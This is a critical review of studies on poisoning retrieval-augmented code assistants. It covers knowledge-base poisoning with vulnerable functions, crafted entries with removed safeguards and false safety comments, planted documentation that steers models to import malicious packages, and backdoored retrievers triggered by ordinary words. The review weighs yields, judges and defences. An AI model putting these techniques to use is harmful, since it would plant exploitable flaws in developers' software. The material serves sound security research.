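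With BM25, the poisoned share rose slowly to 25 per cent, then jumped to 43 per cent when the attacker planted the last fifth of the entries. Those entries match the functions furthest from their groups' centres, and they added more than the first 60 per cent of entries did. The entries matching unusual functions therefore seem to have affected the most requests under BM25. This may be because a few functions contain a lot of English text, such as long comments, and so share words with many different requests. The researchers do not discuss the jump, which could also be an error in that one measurement.

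### BM25 no longer protects the model

In the targeted attack, the attacker planted only functions that suited the request. BM25 mostly failed to find such functions, which kept the poisoned share low. A generalized attacker plants vulnerable code throughout the store, so even an unrelated function that BM25 retrieves may be poisoned. At 100 per cent poisoning, Llama-3's vulnerability rate was 40 per cent with BM25 and 38 per cent with JINA.

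Still, an unrelated example does less damage. At 100 per cent, both retrievers supplied a vulnerable example for nearly the same share of requests, but vulnerability rates rose by 20 to 25 points with JINA and by 10 to 18 with BM25. This comparison is better evidence than the targeted experiment's similarity bands that models copy closely matching examples more readily, because in those bands the share of poisoned examples rose along with similarity. The judge's extra patterns for unrelated vulnerable examples should, if anything, raise the BM25 rates.

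The similarity bands for Scenario II fit this reading. The generated code was vulnerable in 25 per cent of cases when examples were less than 20 per cent similar to the request, and in 47 per cent when they were at least 80 per cent similar. The poisoned share rose from 6 to 29 per cent between these two bands. If half the vulnerable examples led to an additional vulnerable program, that rise would account for about 12 points of the 22-point increase in vulnerable code. Closer copying could explain the rest, although the requests in the two bands may also differ in other ways.

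### One example or three

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with three retrieved examples per prompt, holding the proportion at 60 per cent.

| Retriever | Examples | GPT-4o | Llama-3 | CodeLlama | DeepSeek-Coder | Average | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JINA | One | 38 | 35 | 44 | 42 | 40 | 27 |
| JINA | Three | 36 | 43 | 46 | 43 | 42 | 35 |
| BM25 | One | 34 | 32 | 40 | 36 | 36 | 17 |
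| BM25 | Three | 33 | 36 | 40 | 37 | 36 | 22 |

The study concludes that more examples make vulnerable code more likely. In Scenario II, the evidence for this comes almost entirely from Llama-3, whose rate rose by 8 points with JINA. The other three models' rates changed by −2 to +2 points, too little to interpret given the judge's accuracy.

The retrieved examples did get worse. With JINA, the poisoned share rose by 8 points, from 27 per cent with one example to 35 per cent with three, compared with a 3-point rise in the targeted experiment. At 35 per cent, a prompt with three examples contains 1.05 vulnerable ones on average. If the first is the one JINA would have retrieved alone, it accounts for 0.27 of these, and the second and third average about 0.39 each. That is close to the share of vulnerable code in the whole store, 37.5 per cent at this proportion. The first result is clean more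 often because the flawed version of the requested function may be missing from the store or may rank below the repaired one. The lower results are drawn from related functions, and there is no particular reason for JINA to rank the clean ones higher.

Vulnerability rates barely changed in response. Most models may rely on the first example, or clean examples may offset some of the vulnerable ones. The averages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, because they don't show which prompts mixed clean and vulnerable code.

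### Which flaws carry over

For requests that retrieved vulnerable code, the researchers also broke down the results by type of weakness. They pooled the results from both retrievers and all four models, using five planted entries per request for the targeted attack and a proportion of 60 per cent for the generalized one.

| Weakness | Targeted (%) | Generalized (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site request forgery (CWE-352) | 79 | 78 |
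| Missing authorization (CWE-862) | 71 | 56 |
| Path traversal, access to files outside the intended folder (CWE-22) | 69 | 51 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 62 | 48 |
| Writing outside a memory buffer (CWE-787) | 58 | 43 |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 59 | 57 |
| Command injection in general (CWE-77) | 42 | 53 |
| Improper authentication (CWE-287) | 56 | 60 |
| Unrestricted file upload (CWE-434) | 36 | 26 |

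Of the 25 types in the full list, 18 had a lower rate in the generalized attack, five had a higher one, and two had the same rate in both. The lower rates may be due to the mix of retrievers, which is a simpler explanation than generalized poisoning being worse at passing on a flaw once the model has seen it. BM25 supplied about 13 per cent of the vulnerable examples in the targeted attack (6 of 47, going by the poisoned shares) and about 39 per cent in the generalized attack (17 of 44). Its examples are usually less relevant, and models copy less from those. Separate figures for JINA would show whether any difference remains.

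Some of the changes may be noise. Operating-system command injection is a special case of command injection, yet its rate fell by 2 points while the general type's rose by 11. The study doesn't report how many requests each figure is based on, and some types may have very few.

Cross-site request forgery stands out because its rate is close to 80 per cent in both scenarios. The usual protection is a secret token that the server checks with each command, but a standalone function may leave that check to another part of the application. Models might therefore omit the check whatever example they are given, and the judge might flag the omission even where the rest of the application would perform it.

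Among programming languages, C++ had the highest average rate with both retrievers, at 46 per cent with JINA and 44 per cent with BM25. Java had the lowest rate with JINA (38 per cent), and C had the lowest with BM25 (34 per cent). As in the targeted experiment, there are no clean-store rates by language to compare these with.

### A handful of entries against thousands

Lin and colleagues argue that hiding developers' intentions forces attackers to plant far more entries. A targeted attacker reaches a poisoned share of 38 per cent with one entry, while a generalized attacker needs 9,642 entries, a proportion of 80 per cent, to reach 35 per cent. Li and colleagues similarly say that ordinary knowledge-base poisoning usually takes many planted samples.

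The two numbers measure different things. To obtain the 38 per cent average, the researchers ran 12,053 separate tests and planted one entry for one request in each. The 9,642 entries were in one store and served all 12,053 requests.

A fairer measure of cost is the number of poisoned retrievals per planted entry:

$$\text{yield} = \frac{\text{poisoned share} \times \text{number of requests}}{\text{number of planted entries}}$$

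At a proportion of 20 per cent, the generalized attacker plants about 2,410 entries. With JINA, 9 per cent of the 12,053 requests (about 1,085) retrieve a planted entry, a yield of 0.45 requests per entry planted. For the targeted attack with one entry per request, the yield equals the poisoned share, 0.38. The table gives the same calculation for other budgets.

| Attack | Entries planted for all requests | Yield with JINA | Yield with BM25 |
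|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, one per request | 12,053 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Targeted, five per request | 60,265 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Generalized, 20% | 2,410 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Generalized, 80% | 9,642 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Generalized, 100% | 12,053 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Each generalized entry was therefore at least as productive as a targeted one. The advantage was sixfold with BM25 and small with JINA, although at 20 per cent the JINA advantage was too large to be explained by rounding (the yield lies between 0.42 and 0.48).

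The generalized attack's small advantage with JINA may come from how the attackers search for code. The targeted attacker compares an English request with vulnerable functions and may sometimes miss the flawed version of the requested function. The generalized attacker compares code with code, which makes it very easy to match two versions of a function that differ by a line or two. This would also explain why the targeted attack needed seven entries per request to reach a poisoned share of 42 per cent, which the generalized attack reached with one entry per function.

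The two attacks also become more similar as they grow. A targeted attacker who planted one entry for every request in a single store would add 12,053 vulnerable functions, mostly the same ones that the generalized attacker plants at 100 per cent.

The researchers' comparison is still correct for an attacker interested in one particular request. Someone who wants a flaw in a certain company's login page, and knows roughly how its developers will phrase the request, can plant one entry. Without that knowledge, the attacker would have to poison most of the store for the same chance of success. The ratio of 9,642 to one measures the value of that knowledge. An attacker who would be satisfied with a flaw in anybody's code gains much less from it, and could plant a hundred entries instead of thousands. At a yield of 0.45, those would reach about 45 of the 12,053 requests. Lin and colleagues tested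 no proportion between zero and 20 per cent, so this estimate assumes that the linear relationship holds in that range.

### What the attacker is allowed to know

The generalized attacker needs access to every function in the knowledge base to run k-means, although the study describes the attacker as poisoning it "blindly". That access is realistic if a company retrieves from a public dataset, but an outsider would have to guess what a private knowledge base contains.

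Attackers who have to guess what a knowledge base contains may do nearly as well as those who can see it, judging by the experiments of Li and colleagues. Some of their attackers clustered the actual knowledge base, and others clustered public code that was generally longer and more complex. In both cases, a planted function ranked first for 13.4 per cent of the targeted requests, averaged over three target words (calculated). The attackers who could not see the knowledge base did better on the word "given" but worse on "file". The attackers also relied on a tampered retriever, which may have mattered more than their choice of functions.

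The test requests give the attacker a larger advantage, because each describes a function whose flawed version the attacker already has. Existing vulnerable code will rarely fit real requests so well. Gadey and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks for an endpoint that downloads log files. A vulnerable function that extracts archives may have the same weakness, path traversal, but it does a different job, so the retriever may not select it or the model may not reproduce the flaw.

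When Lin and colleagues evaluated CodeGuarder, they used the same clustering attack at a proportion of 10 per cent, but took the requests from a different dataset than the store. Without the defence, the average security rate fell only from 60.84 to 60.05 per cent. Part of the reason is the smaller budget. At a yield of 0.45, a proportion of 10 per cent would give a poisoned share of 4.5 per cent. If half of those examples led to an additional vulnerable program, the rate would fall by about 2 points. The measured fall of 0.8 points is smaller still, as one would expect if planted code fits the requests less well. But the checker was also different, and a gap this small could have several causes.

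Duplicates can also distort the budget. In that test, the attacker had 950 vulnerable functions to fill about 1,205 places, so at least 255 entries were repeats. A second copy of an entry adds almost nothing when the prompt has room for one example. Repeats were probably less common in the 2025 study, where nearly every function has its own flawed version, but the researchers calculate the budget as a share of the store and do not report how many different entries they planted. If they planted fewer than 2,410 different entries at 20 per cent, the yield per different entry was higher than 0.45.

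The last simplification probably makes the attack look less effective than it would be in practice. The experiment requests each of the 12,053 functions exactly once, so an obscure driver routine counts as much as a login form. Developers request some functions far more often than others, and generalized poisoning is designed to exploit this. If a knowledge base contained many login functions because developers often need them, vulnerable versions of those functions could come up repeatedly. Weighting requests by how often developers make them could therefore give a higher yield for the most common functions than the one calculated here.

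## Entries built to carry a chosen flaw: CodePoisonRAG

In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey and colleagues have the attacker take safe code for a task that developers are likely to request and insert a flaw of the attacker's choice. An attacker who instead copies existing vulnerable functions is limited to the tasks and flaws those functions already have.

The attacker knows the task, such as downloading a log file, but not the wording of the request. They cannot see or query the victim's system, and they plant at most one entry per task.

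### Removing the safeguard

The attacker first picks a flaw that suits the task. A function that queries a database can plausibly contain an SQL injection flaw, and one that copies text into memory can contain a buffer overflow. Changing the task to fit the flaw could stop the retriever from matching the entry to the request.

The first step, which Gadey and colleagues call vulnerability injection, alters the path that untrusted input takes through the function. Input enters at a *source*, such as a web request, and reaches a *sink*, an operation that hostile input can make dangerous, such as opening a file or running a command. Safe code checks or cleans the input in between. The attacker replaces that safeguard with a *passthrough*, an operation that handles the input without making it safe, but keeps the function's purpose and structure.

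In the file-download example, a Java function receives a file name from a web request, adds it to the path of the log folder and returns the file's contents. The safe version checks the name to confine the path to that folder, while the poisoned version only trims spaces from the ends of the name. Someone can then read other files on the server by sending a name that leads out of the folder. Trimming looks like input cleaning, and both versions return the same file for any ordinary name, so a quick reading or a simple test is unlikely to reveal the difference.

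The second step, *semantic mislabeling*, changes only the comments. The attacker adds a claim that the code already handles the danger it contains, for instance that it validates all file paths. The attacker hopes that the security vocabulary will bring the entry closer to requests that mention security, and that the model will be more likely to copy the code.

Gadey and colleagues wrote the 65 Java entries by hand. They generated the 20 C entries with a language model and then checked them for coherence, so an attacker could probably produce many more with little skilled work.

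### Set-up

The clean store holds the same 12,053 repaired functions used in the 2025 poisoning study, and the first-stage retriever is again JINA. A re-ranker then chooses the three examples that go into the prompt. The 85 planted entries cover ten kinds of weakness and make up 0.7 per cent of the enlarged store.

Gadey and colleagues generated the code with three open models, Qwen 3.5 9B, Code Llama 13B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B. They ran the models on a laptop at temperature zero, with any built-in reasoning mode switched off, so the results don't show whether a model would detect the missing safeguard if it reasoned first.

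Because a success requires both retrieval and the chosen flaw, the attack success rate (ASR) is the product of two shares, which are worth keeping apart:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{requests that retrieve the entry}}{\text{all requests}} \times \frac{\text{retrieving requests with flawed output}}{\text{requests that retrieve the entry}}$$

### Results by weakness

Each of the 85 planted entries was among the three examples for its request, so the first share was 1 for every model. The table shows how many programs contained the chosen flaw. The "clean" column shows the results when safe counterparts replaced the planted entries.

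| Weakness | Tasks | Code Llama, clean | Code Llama, no false comments | Code Llama, full attack | Qwen, full attack | DeepSeek-Coder, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cross-site scripting, unescaped input in a web page (CWE-79) | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
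| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 10 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Code injection, running input as code (CWE-94) | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reading or writing outside a buffer (CWE-119) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Buffer overflow from an unchecked copy (CWE-120) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Rebuilding program objects from untrusted data (CWE-502) | 10 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Server-side request forgery, making a server contact an address the attacker picks (CWE-918) | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
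| Total | 85 | 25 | 77 | 79 | 68 | 68 |

The attack succeeded for 93 per cent of requests with Code Llama and 80 per cent with both DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen. Qwen, the only general-purpose model of the three, was as susceptible as DeepSeek-Coder. This is some evidence against the 2025 study's view that code-specialised models are more susceptible.

Code Llama wrote the chosen flaw in 25 of the 85 programs when its examples were clean, so the attack added 54 flawed programs, a rise of 64 percentage points. The gain depends heavily on the weakness. The count rose from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10 for code injection, but only from 6 to 10 for cross-site scripting, because Code Llama usually left the input unescaped even with clean examples. Gadey and colleagues report no clean results for Qwen or DeepSeek-Coder, so how much of those models' 80 per cent is due to the attack is unknown.

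With only five or ten tasks per weakness, a single verdict changes the success rate by 20 or 10 percentage points respectively. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 72 per cent (calculated). Gaps of one or two tasks are therefore not worth interpreting, but the difference between DeepSeek-Coder's 4 out of 10 for input validation and the other two models' 10 out of 10 is probably real.

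The attack on object rebuilding worked for 5 of 10 tasks with every model, and false comments in the entry made no difference for Code Llama. The attack may have failed on the same five tasks each time. Gadey and colleagues suggest that models often replace the dangerous operation with a safer one.

### Why every entry got through

Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* that many other poisoning attacks on retrieval systems weaken substantially when the system splits documents into chunks and re-ranks the results. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* likewise showed that re-ranking can greatly reduce the effect of earlier attacks on question-answering systems.

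The planted functions actually do what the developer asks for, so a re-ranker that selects for relevance should keep them. But Gadey and colleagues give no results without the re-ranker, so it is unclear whether it removed any competing entries or made little difference.

The test was also fairly easy to pass because each request describes the function in the corresponding entry. The experiment therefore covers only the case in which the attacker has guessed the task correctly, and it does not estimate how often that would happen.

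The attack also benefits from the prompt having room for three retrieved entries. The attacker built the planted entries from repaired functions in ReposVul, the dataset that also fills the clean store, so the safe originals were probably still there. Both a planted entry and its original can therefore reach the model, whereas with room for only one, the original might have been retrieved instead, as seems to have happened about half the time in the 2025 study. There are no figures for how often a planted entry ranked first.

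The 2025 study left open whether clean examples can offset a vulnerable one in the same prompt. Here, Code Llama reproduced the chosen flaw 79 times out of 85, so if the other two examples were usually clean, they did little to protect the model. The planted entry was probably the best match for the request, which may have mattered more than the number of clean examples. However, the store held up to ten poisoned entries for the same weakness, so some prompts may have contained several.

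### The clean counterparts may not be twins

Gadey and colleagues also used CodeBLEU to compare the generated code with the planted entries and with the safe functions those entries were made from. CodeBLEU measures how similar two programs are in wording, structure and data flow, with a maximum score of 1. Qwen's programs averaged 0.594 against the planted entries and 0.169 against the safe originals. Gadey and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the planted code shaped the output.

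The gap between 0.594 and 0.169 is odd if the entries resemble the file-download example, whose two versions differ in one operation. Any program close to one version would be almost as close to the other. Such a large gap suggests that many entries are substantial rewrites. That would also help explain the perfect retrieval score, because a request written for the new version would match that version better than it would match the original.

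This affects the comparison with clean counterparts, which also came from the repaired side of ReposVul. If they matched the requests loosely, Code Llama probably had to write more of the program itself, and the 25 flaws partly reflect how it usually writes code. A safe version that matched as closely as the poisoned one might have led to fewer flaws. The rise from 25 to 79 is still a reasonable measure of what the attacker gains over a clean store, but a poorer measure of the effect of removing one safeguard from an otherwise identical example.

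### False comments and reworded requests

Removing the false safety comments only reduced the attack's successes from 79 to 77, and the whole difference came from SQL injection. The comments can't have been very important for retrieval either, because each of those 77 successes required the entry to reach the prompt.

A defence that strips comments from retrieved code would therefore have stopped almost none of the attacks in this test. Gadey and colleagues ran the test only on Code Llama, with no defence in place. The false comments could matter more when a system warns the model about likely flaws, because they contradict the warning. With CodeGuarder's security advice in the prompt, the full attack still succeeded for 40 to 71 per cent of requests, but that test was not repeated without the false comments.

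To check whether the attack depends on exact wording, Gadey and colleagues paraphrased all 85 requests and left the entries unchanged. The average similarity between a request and its entry fell from 0.77 to 0.72. Every entry still reached the prompt, and Code Llama produced the chosen flaw 78 times. Compared with the original wording, the attack succeeded on one fewer task each for input validation and command injection, and on one more for SQL injection.

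This is good evidence that a targeted attacker does not need the developer's exact sentence, which the 2025 study gave the attacker. But a paraphrase keeps the content of the original request. Real developers may leave out details, ask for two functions at once or describe the goal without naming the operation, and similarity could then fall by much more than 0.05.

### How far to trust the judge

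The judge, GLM-5.1, received the name of the chosen weakness and a short rule describing the pattern to look for. To call a program vulnerable, it had to identify the source, the sink and any steps between them in the main block of code. It was told to treat incomplete programs and programs in the wrong language as safe. These instructions should reduce false alarms.

The rules may also be too narrow. The CWE-120 rule covers unbounded uses of the C functions `sprintf` and `scanf`, and the rule for improper input validation covers only user input that a C function treats as a format string. Those patterns match the planted entries. With clean examples, Code Llama might have written the same weakness in a form the rules miss, which would make 25 too low.

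Gadey and colleagues tried DeepSeek-Coder-V2 as a second judge of Qwen's 85 programs. Under the same rules, it classified all of them as vulnerable. Its verdicts differed from GLM-5.1's on 17 programs, a fifth of the total. DeepSeek-Coder is also one of the three models under attack, and it may be poor at recognising when a program has dealt with a danger. Gadey and colleagues prefer GLM-5.1 because it is larger and more cautious. That is sensible, but a cautious judge can still be wrong, and they report no manual check of either judge's verdicts.

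Judge errors are unlikely to account for the main result for Code Llama, because GLM-5.1 judged both the clean and the poisoned programs and the counts are far apart. But they make the exact percentages uncertain, especially for Qwen, whose rate has no clean baseline for comparison. The judge was also supposed to confirm that each program fitted the request, but nobody ran functional tests, so it is unclear how many of the programs work.

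### The comparison with existing vulnerable code

For the four weaknesses that both studies cover, Gadey and colleagues report an average success rate of 97 per cent with Code Llama, against 67 per cent in the 2025 study. The two rates are not directly comparable. The 2025 rate excludes requests that retrieved no vulnerable example, which makes it higher. It also combines results from JINA and BM25, and it comes from prompts with one example, different tasks and a different judge, which accepted any of several flaw patterns, while GLM-5.1 checked for one.

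Purpose-built entries plausibly work better, since they fit the task and their flaw lies on the path that the requested code needs. How much better cannot be determined from the two percentages. That would require planting both kinds of entry in the same store, for the same requests, and having the same judge assess all the programs. The claim that the earlier attack often needs several entries per request is also weak, because the first entry accounted for most of its effect.

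### Requests the attacker did not anticipate

A targeted entry stays in the store after its intended request, and other developers may retrieve it. Gadey and colleagues tested this with 50 CyberSecEval tasks that match neither the planted entries nor the clean functions. They chose the tasks at random from those involving the same ten kinds of weakness and left all 85 entries in place.

Eight of the 50 requests retrieved a poisoned entry, and six of those eight produced flawed code:

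$$\frac{8}{50} \times \frac{6}{8} = \frac{6}{50} = 12\%$$

For anticipated requests, the same calculation for Code Llama gives $85/85 \times 79/85 = 93\%$. Most of the drop comes from less frequent retrieval. Flawed code was still common once an entry reached the prompt, although eight cases give only a rough idea of how common. The retrieval rate is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of about 8 to 29 per cent (calculated).

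Eight is far more than chance would produce. If the system had picked three functions at random for each request, about one request in 50 would have received a poisoned entry. The rate was probably higher because tasks prone to the same weakness resemble one another. Requests that risk SQL injection, for instance, all involve databases. Requests sampled at random from everything developers ask for would probably have retrieved fewer poisoned entries.

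It is harder to say whether the poisoned entries caused the six flaws. Gadey and colleagues report no clean baseline for these requests. They also don't name the model that wrote the code, say how many of the other 42 programs were flawed, or specify which weakness counted as a success for a request that had no planted entry of its own.

The missing baseline is a particular problem with this benchmark because its tasks come from insecure code. In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) used an automatic detector to find risky lines in open-source projects. They then had a language model turn the surrounding code into an instruction, or used the ten preceding lines as a prompt to complete. They wanted to test whether a model would repeat the original mistake. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), the edition that Gadey and colleagues cite, describes the prompts as likely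 to lead to insecure code.

Bhatt and colleagues found that seven models from 2023 made insecure suggestions 30 per cent of the time without any retrieved examples. At that rate, two or three of the eight requests would have produced flawed code without poisoning, and the chance of six or more doing so would be about 1 per cent (calculated). At a rate of 50 per cent, that chance would be 14 per cent. The higher rate is conceivable for some tasks, since Code Llama wrote cross-site scripting flaws in 6 of 10 programs when given clean examples in the main experiment. The poisoned entries probably caused some of the six flaws, but the data are not enough to determine how many.

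The retrieval result doesn't depend on any judge, and it makes the distinction between targeted and generalized poisoning less clear. The 50 prompts had room for 150 examples, three per request, and at least eight of those were poisoned, a share of 5 per cent or more. In the 2025 study's generalized attack, 2,410 planted functions gave a poisoned share of 9 per cent with JINA, only a few points above the share reached here with 85 entries written for other tasks. The two shares are not directly comparable, because the 2025 requests covered the whole store, while these 50 were selected for the weaknesses the attacker had targeted. Even so, an attacker who writes entries for common tasks may reach a fair number of requests they didn't predict. Running the same 50 requests against the clean store would show how much harm that does.

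## Poisoned library documentation and backdoored retrievers

An attacker can make a coding assistant unsafe by planting documentation that recommends a malicious package, tampering with the retriever, or hiding characters in the text that the retriever compares. None of these attacks relies on flawed example code, and some require little knowledge of developers' requests but much more control over the system.

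### ImportSnare: documentation that recommends a malicious package

Most programs import *packages*, ready-made code that developers install from public registries such as PyPI, the main one for Python. Anyone can upload a malicious package there, but it does little harm if nobody hears of it. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) planted documentation to make models recommend such packages.

The attack requires the model to rely on retrieved documents and the developer to trust the model. The documents lead the model to import, say, `matplotlib_safe` instead of the plotting package `matplotlib`. The developer runs the code, sees an error about a missing package, installs the package and runs the code again, which also runs the attacker's code. Ye and colleagues tested models but not developers, so their success rates count import statements rather than installations.

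A program generated from poisoned documentation may contain no flaw of its own. Ye and colleagues ran three code-checking tools on Python programs written by DeepSeek-V3 and found no significant difference between those generated from poisoned and clean documentation, after correcting for multiple comparisons. A scanner that looks only for unsafe code would therefore probably miss this attack.

The attacker poisons a genuine document by adding a meaningless string, which makes the document more similar to likely requests, and a comment that presents the malicious package as the better choice. The attacker doesn't know the actual requests but has a large sample of similar ones. Ye and colleagues used 80 per cent of their collected programming questions to build the poisoned documents and the other 20 per cent for testing. Because the test questions came from the same datasets, they probably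 resembled the attacker's sample more closely than a particular company's requests would.

ImportSnare falls between targeted and generalized poisoning because the attacker has to know which package a developer is likely to need and roughly what developers ask about it, but not any individual request.

The table shows how often four of the models imported the attacker's package. Each prompt contained ten retrieved documents.

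| Package imitated | Poisoned share of the store (%) | Poisoned documents among the ten | GPT-4o-mini (%) | GPT-4o (%) | DeepSeek-V3 (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (Python) | 0.15 | 7.4 | 68 | 10 | 27 | 26 |
| pandas (Python) | 0.21 | 6.9 | 36 | 38 | 16 | 23 |
| numpy (Python) | 0.17 | 4.8 | 19 | 21 | 1 | 4 |
| scraper (Rust) | 0.27 | 9.4 | 63 | 67 | 65 | 96 |
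| uuid (JavaScript) | 2.81 | 1.7 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 |

A model with clean documentation is very unlikely to import an invented package, so the attack accounts for nearly all of each success rate. In the 2025 poisoning study, by contrast, vulnerability rates were already high with a clean store.

Ye and colleagues summarise their results as success rates above 50 per cent for popular packages such as matplotlib and seaborn. Excluding the small model that the attacker used to prepare the documents, matplotlib reached that level only with GPT-4o-mini. Seaborn reached it with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, but for only one of five planted names, `malware_seaborn`. The name's meaning evidently had little effect on the models' output. However, the published percentages fit a test of only 15 seaborn requests, in which 53 per cent is eight successes (calculated).

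Misspelled names, such as the one planted for numpy, generally did worse, perhaps because models correct typing errors. Ye and colleagues also suggest that models have learned to avoid some known malicious packages. But the name planted for scraper belonged to a real malicious package and had the highest success rate in the table with every model except GPT-4o-mini. Ye and colleagues attribute the low rates for JavaScript to its more flexible ways of importing code. A simpler explanation is that the retriever selected far fewer poisoned documents.

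### A small share of the store, a large share of the prompt

The matplotlib attack poisoned 0.15 per cent of the store, but about 74 per cent of the retrieved documents were poisoned. Most of the store was unrelated to matplotlib, so it did not compete with the planted documents. Ye and colleagues report that the attack on DeepSeek-V3 began to work when 0.01 per cent of the store was poisoned. The poisoned documents were then about 3 per cent of those that mentioned matplotlib, which is a better measure of the attacker's task. In a much larger store, the same number of poisoned documents would be a smaller share of the total but would face more competition from genuine matplotlib documentation.

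The attack worked better when the attacker prepared the documents with the same retriever that the victim used. When Ye and colleagues switched the victim to each of three other retrievers, the attack's success rate with GPT-4o-mini fell from 36 per cent to between 1 and 30 per cent for pandas, and from 45 per cent to between 0 and 13 per cent for scikit-learn, a machine-learning package. A company that uses an unusual or private retriever may therefore be harder to attack, although an attacker could prepare documents for several retrievers.

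A plain comment recommending the false matplotlib package, with no text added to improve its ranking, still succeeded for 19 per cent of requests with GPT-4o-mini. For scipy, a scientific computing package, the plain comment succeeded more often than the full attack (29 per cent compared with 24 per cent).

Ye and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 as a detector of harmful code and suspicious packages. It detected some attacks, but checking individual documents worked poorly. Checking the whole prompt worked better but would be expensive at scale, while checking only the generated code was cheaper and less accurate. A list of approved packages would block an invented name however the model came to recommend it. They object that such a list could further entrench the few packages that models already favour, though this is probably a minor drawback for a company that already reviews its packages.

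### A backdoor in the retriever

In December 2025, Li and colleagues studied an attack that compromises the retriever itself. The attacker publishes a tampered retriever on a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face, perhaps presented as an improved version of a popular one, and a developer building a code assistant downloads it. The attacker also gets a few vulnerable functions into the knowledge base. Li and colleagues assume both steps succeed.

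The backdoor activates when a request contains an ordinary word the attacker chose, and makes the retriever favour code that contains a hidden marker, such as an unusual variable name. The experiments used the words "given", "file" and "get", each of which appeared in 6 to 8 per cent of requests. Developers never type the marker and have no reason to avoid the activating word.

The attacker creates this association through the retriever's normal training. The retriever sees a batch of $B$ requests, each with its correct code, and learns to minimise

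$$\text{loss}_i = \log \sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{(s_{ij} - s_{ii})/\tau}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between request $i$ and code $j$, so $s_{ii}$ is the score of the correct code, and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls as the correct code's score rises above the scores of the other code in the batch. The attacker adds the marker to the correct code for every request that contains, say, "file". Training can then reduce the loss by linking the word with the marker, whatever else the request and the code contain.

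Li and colleagues planted ten vulnerable functions in a store of about 22,000, less than 0.05 per cent of the total. The table shows the results, in per cent, for requests containing each word when the prompt includes ten retrieved functions.

| Word | Attacker can see the store | Planted code in top five | Planted code in top ten | GPT-4o output vulnerable | DeepSeek-R1 output vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
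| given | Yes | 37 | 51 | 36 | 36 |
| given | No | 51 | 66 | 41 | 39 |
| file | Yes | 50 | 64 | 39 | 42 |
| file | No | 39 | 56 | 30 | 24 |
| get | Yes | 39 | 51 | 34 | 32 |
| get | No | 42 | 54 | 29 | 33 |

The study's best-known results come from the second row. Planted code reached the top five retrieved results for 51.29 per cent of requests, and 41.44 per cent of GPT-4o's programs were vulnerable, compared with between 29 and 39 per cent in the other rows. Li and colleagues attribute the 51.29 per cent figure to an attacker who can see the knowledge base in their introduction, but to one who cannot in their detailed results.

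### How much harm the backdoor adds

Without an attack, 17.56 per cent of GPT-4o's programs and 7.56 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's were vulnerable. These baselines suggest increases of 24 and 31 percentage points for "given" when the attacker cannot see the store.

The same experiments give reason to doubt that baseline. Li and colleagues also tested an older backdoor, BadCode, under the same conditions. It got planted code into the top ten results for only 0.58 per cent of requests, so it should have had almost no effect on the generated code. Yet 22.62 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable, about 15 points more than with no attack. GPT-4o's rate was also higher than with no attack, at 20.71 per cent. The no-attack test may have used different requests, or the judge may have checked its programs differently. Compared with BadCode, the new backdoor added about 21 points for GPT-4o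 and 16 for DeepSeek-R1, which are probably better estimates of its effect.

The judge, DeepSeek-R1, is another source of uncertainty. Li and colleagues compared its verdicts on 100 GPT-4o programs with those of two human reviewers. It detected 71.2 per cent of the vulnerable programs and correctly passed 77.1 per cent of the safe ones, which implies that it flagged 48 of the 100 as vulnerable. The programs came from the "file" test with an unseen store, for which the main results give a rate of only 29.51 per cent. A random sample is very unlikely to differ that much by chance, so the sample or the judging procedure probably differed from the main test.

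The retrieval results do not depend on the judge, and they show how much an attacker gains by tampering with the retriever. For "given" with an unseen store, a planted function ranked first for 16.41 per cent of the relevant requests. In a set of 12,053 requests, the size used in the 2025 poisoning study, ten planted functions would together rank first for about 154 requests, or 15 per function (calculated). Generalized poisoning with an untouched retriever reached about 0.45 requests per planted function. The two studies used different code and retrievers, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

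Li and colleagues call requests that contain the chosen word "targeted", but the attacker doesn't need to anticipate what those requests will ask for. In this respect, the attack resembles generalized poisoning. The attacker doesn't need to know what is in the store either. The main difficulty is getting the victim to install the retriever, so the attack is more relevant to teams that build their own assistant from downloaded models than to users of Copilot, where GitHub runs the search.

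### The defences Li and colleagues tried

On requests without the chosen words, the backdoored retrievers ranked the correct code slightly higher on average than the clean one did, so comparing performance on such requests would not have revealed the backdoor.

Li and colleagues also tested three tools for detecting poisoned data. *Activation clustering* sorts the retriever's internal representations of code into groups and looks for a suspicious one. *Spectral signatures* score how far each sample deviates from the rest. KillBadCode looks for words that make code less predictable. The table gives the percentage of planted functions that each tool flagged.

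| Word | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | KillBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| given | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| file | 55 | 0 | 70 |
| get | 75 | 0 | 55 |

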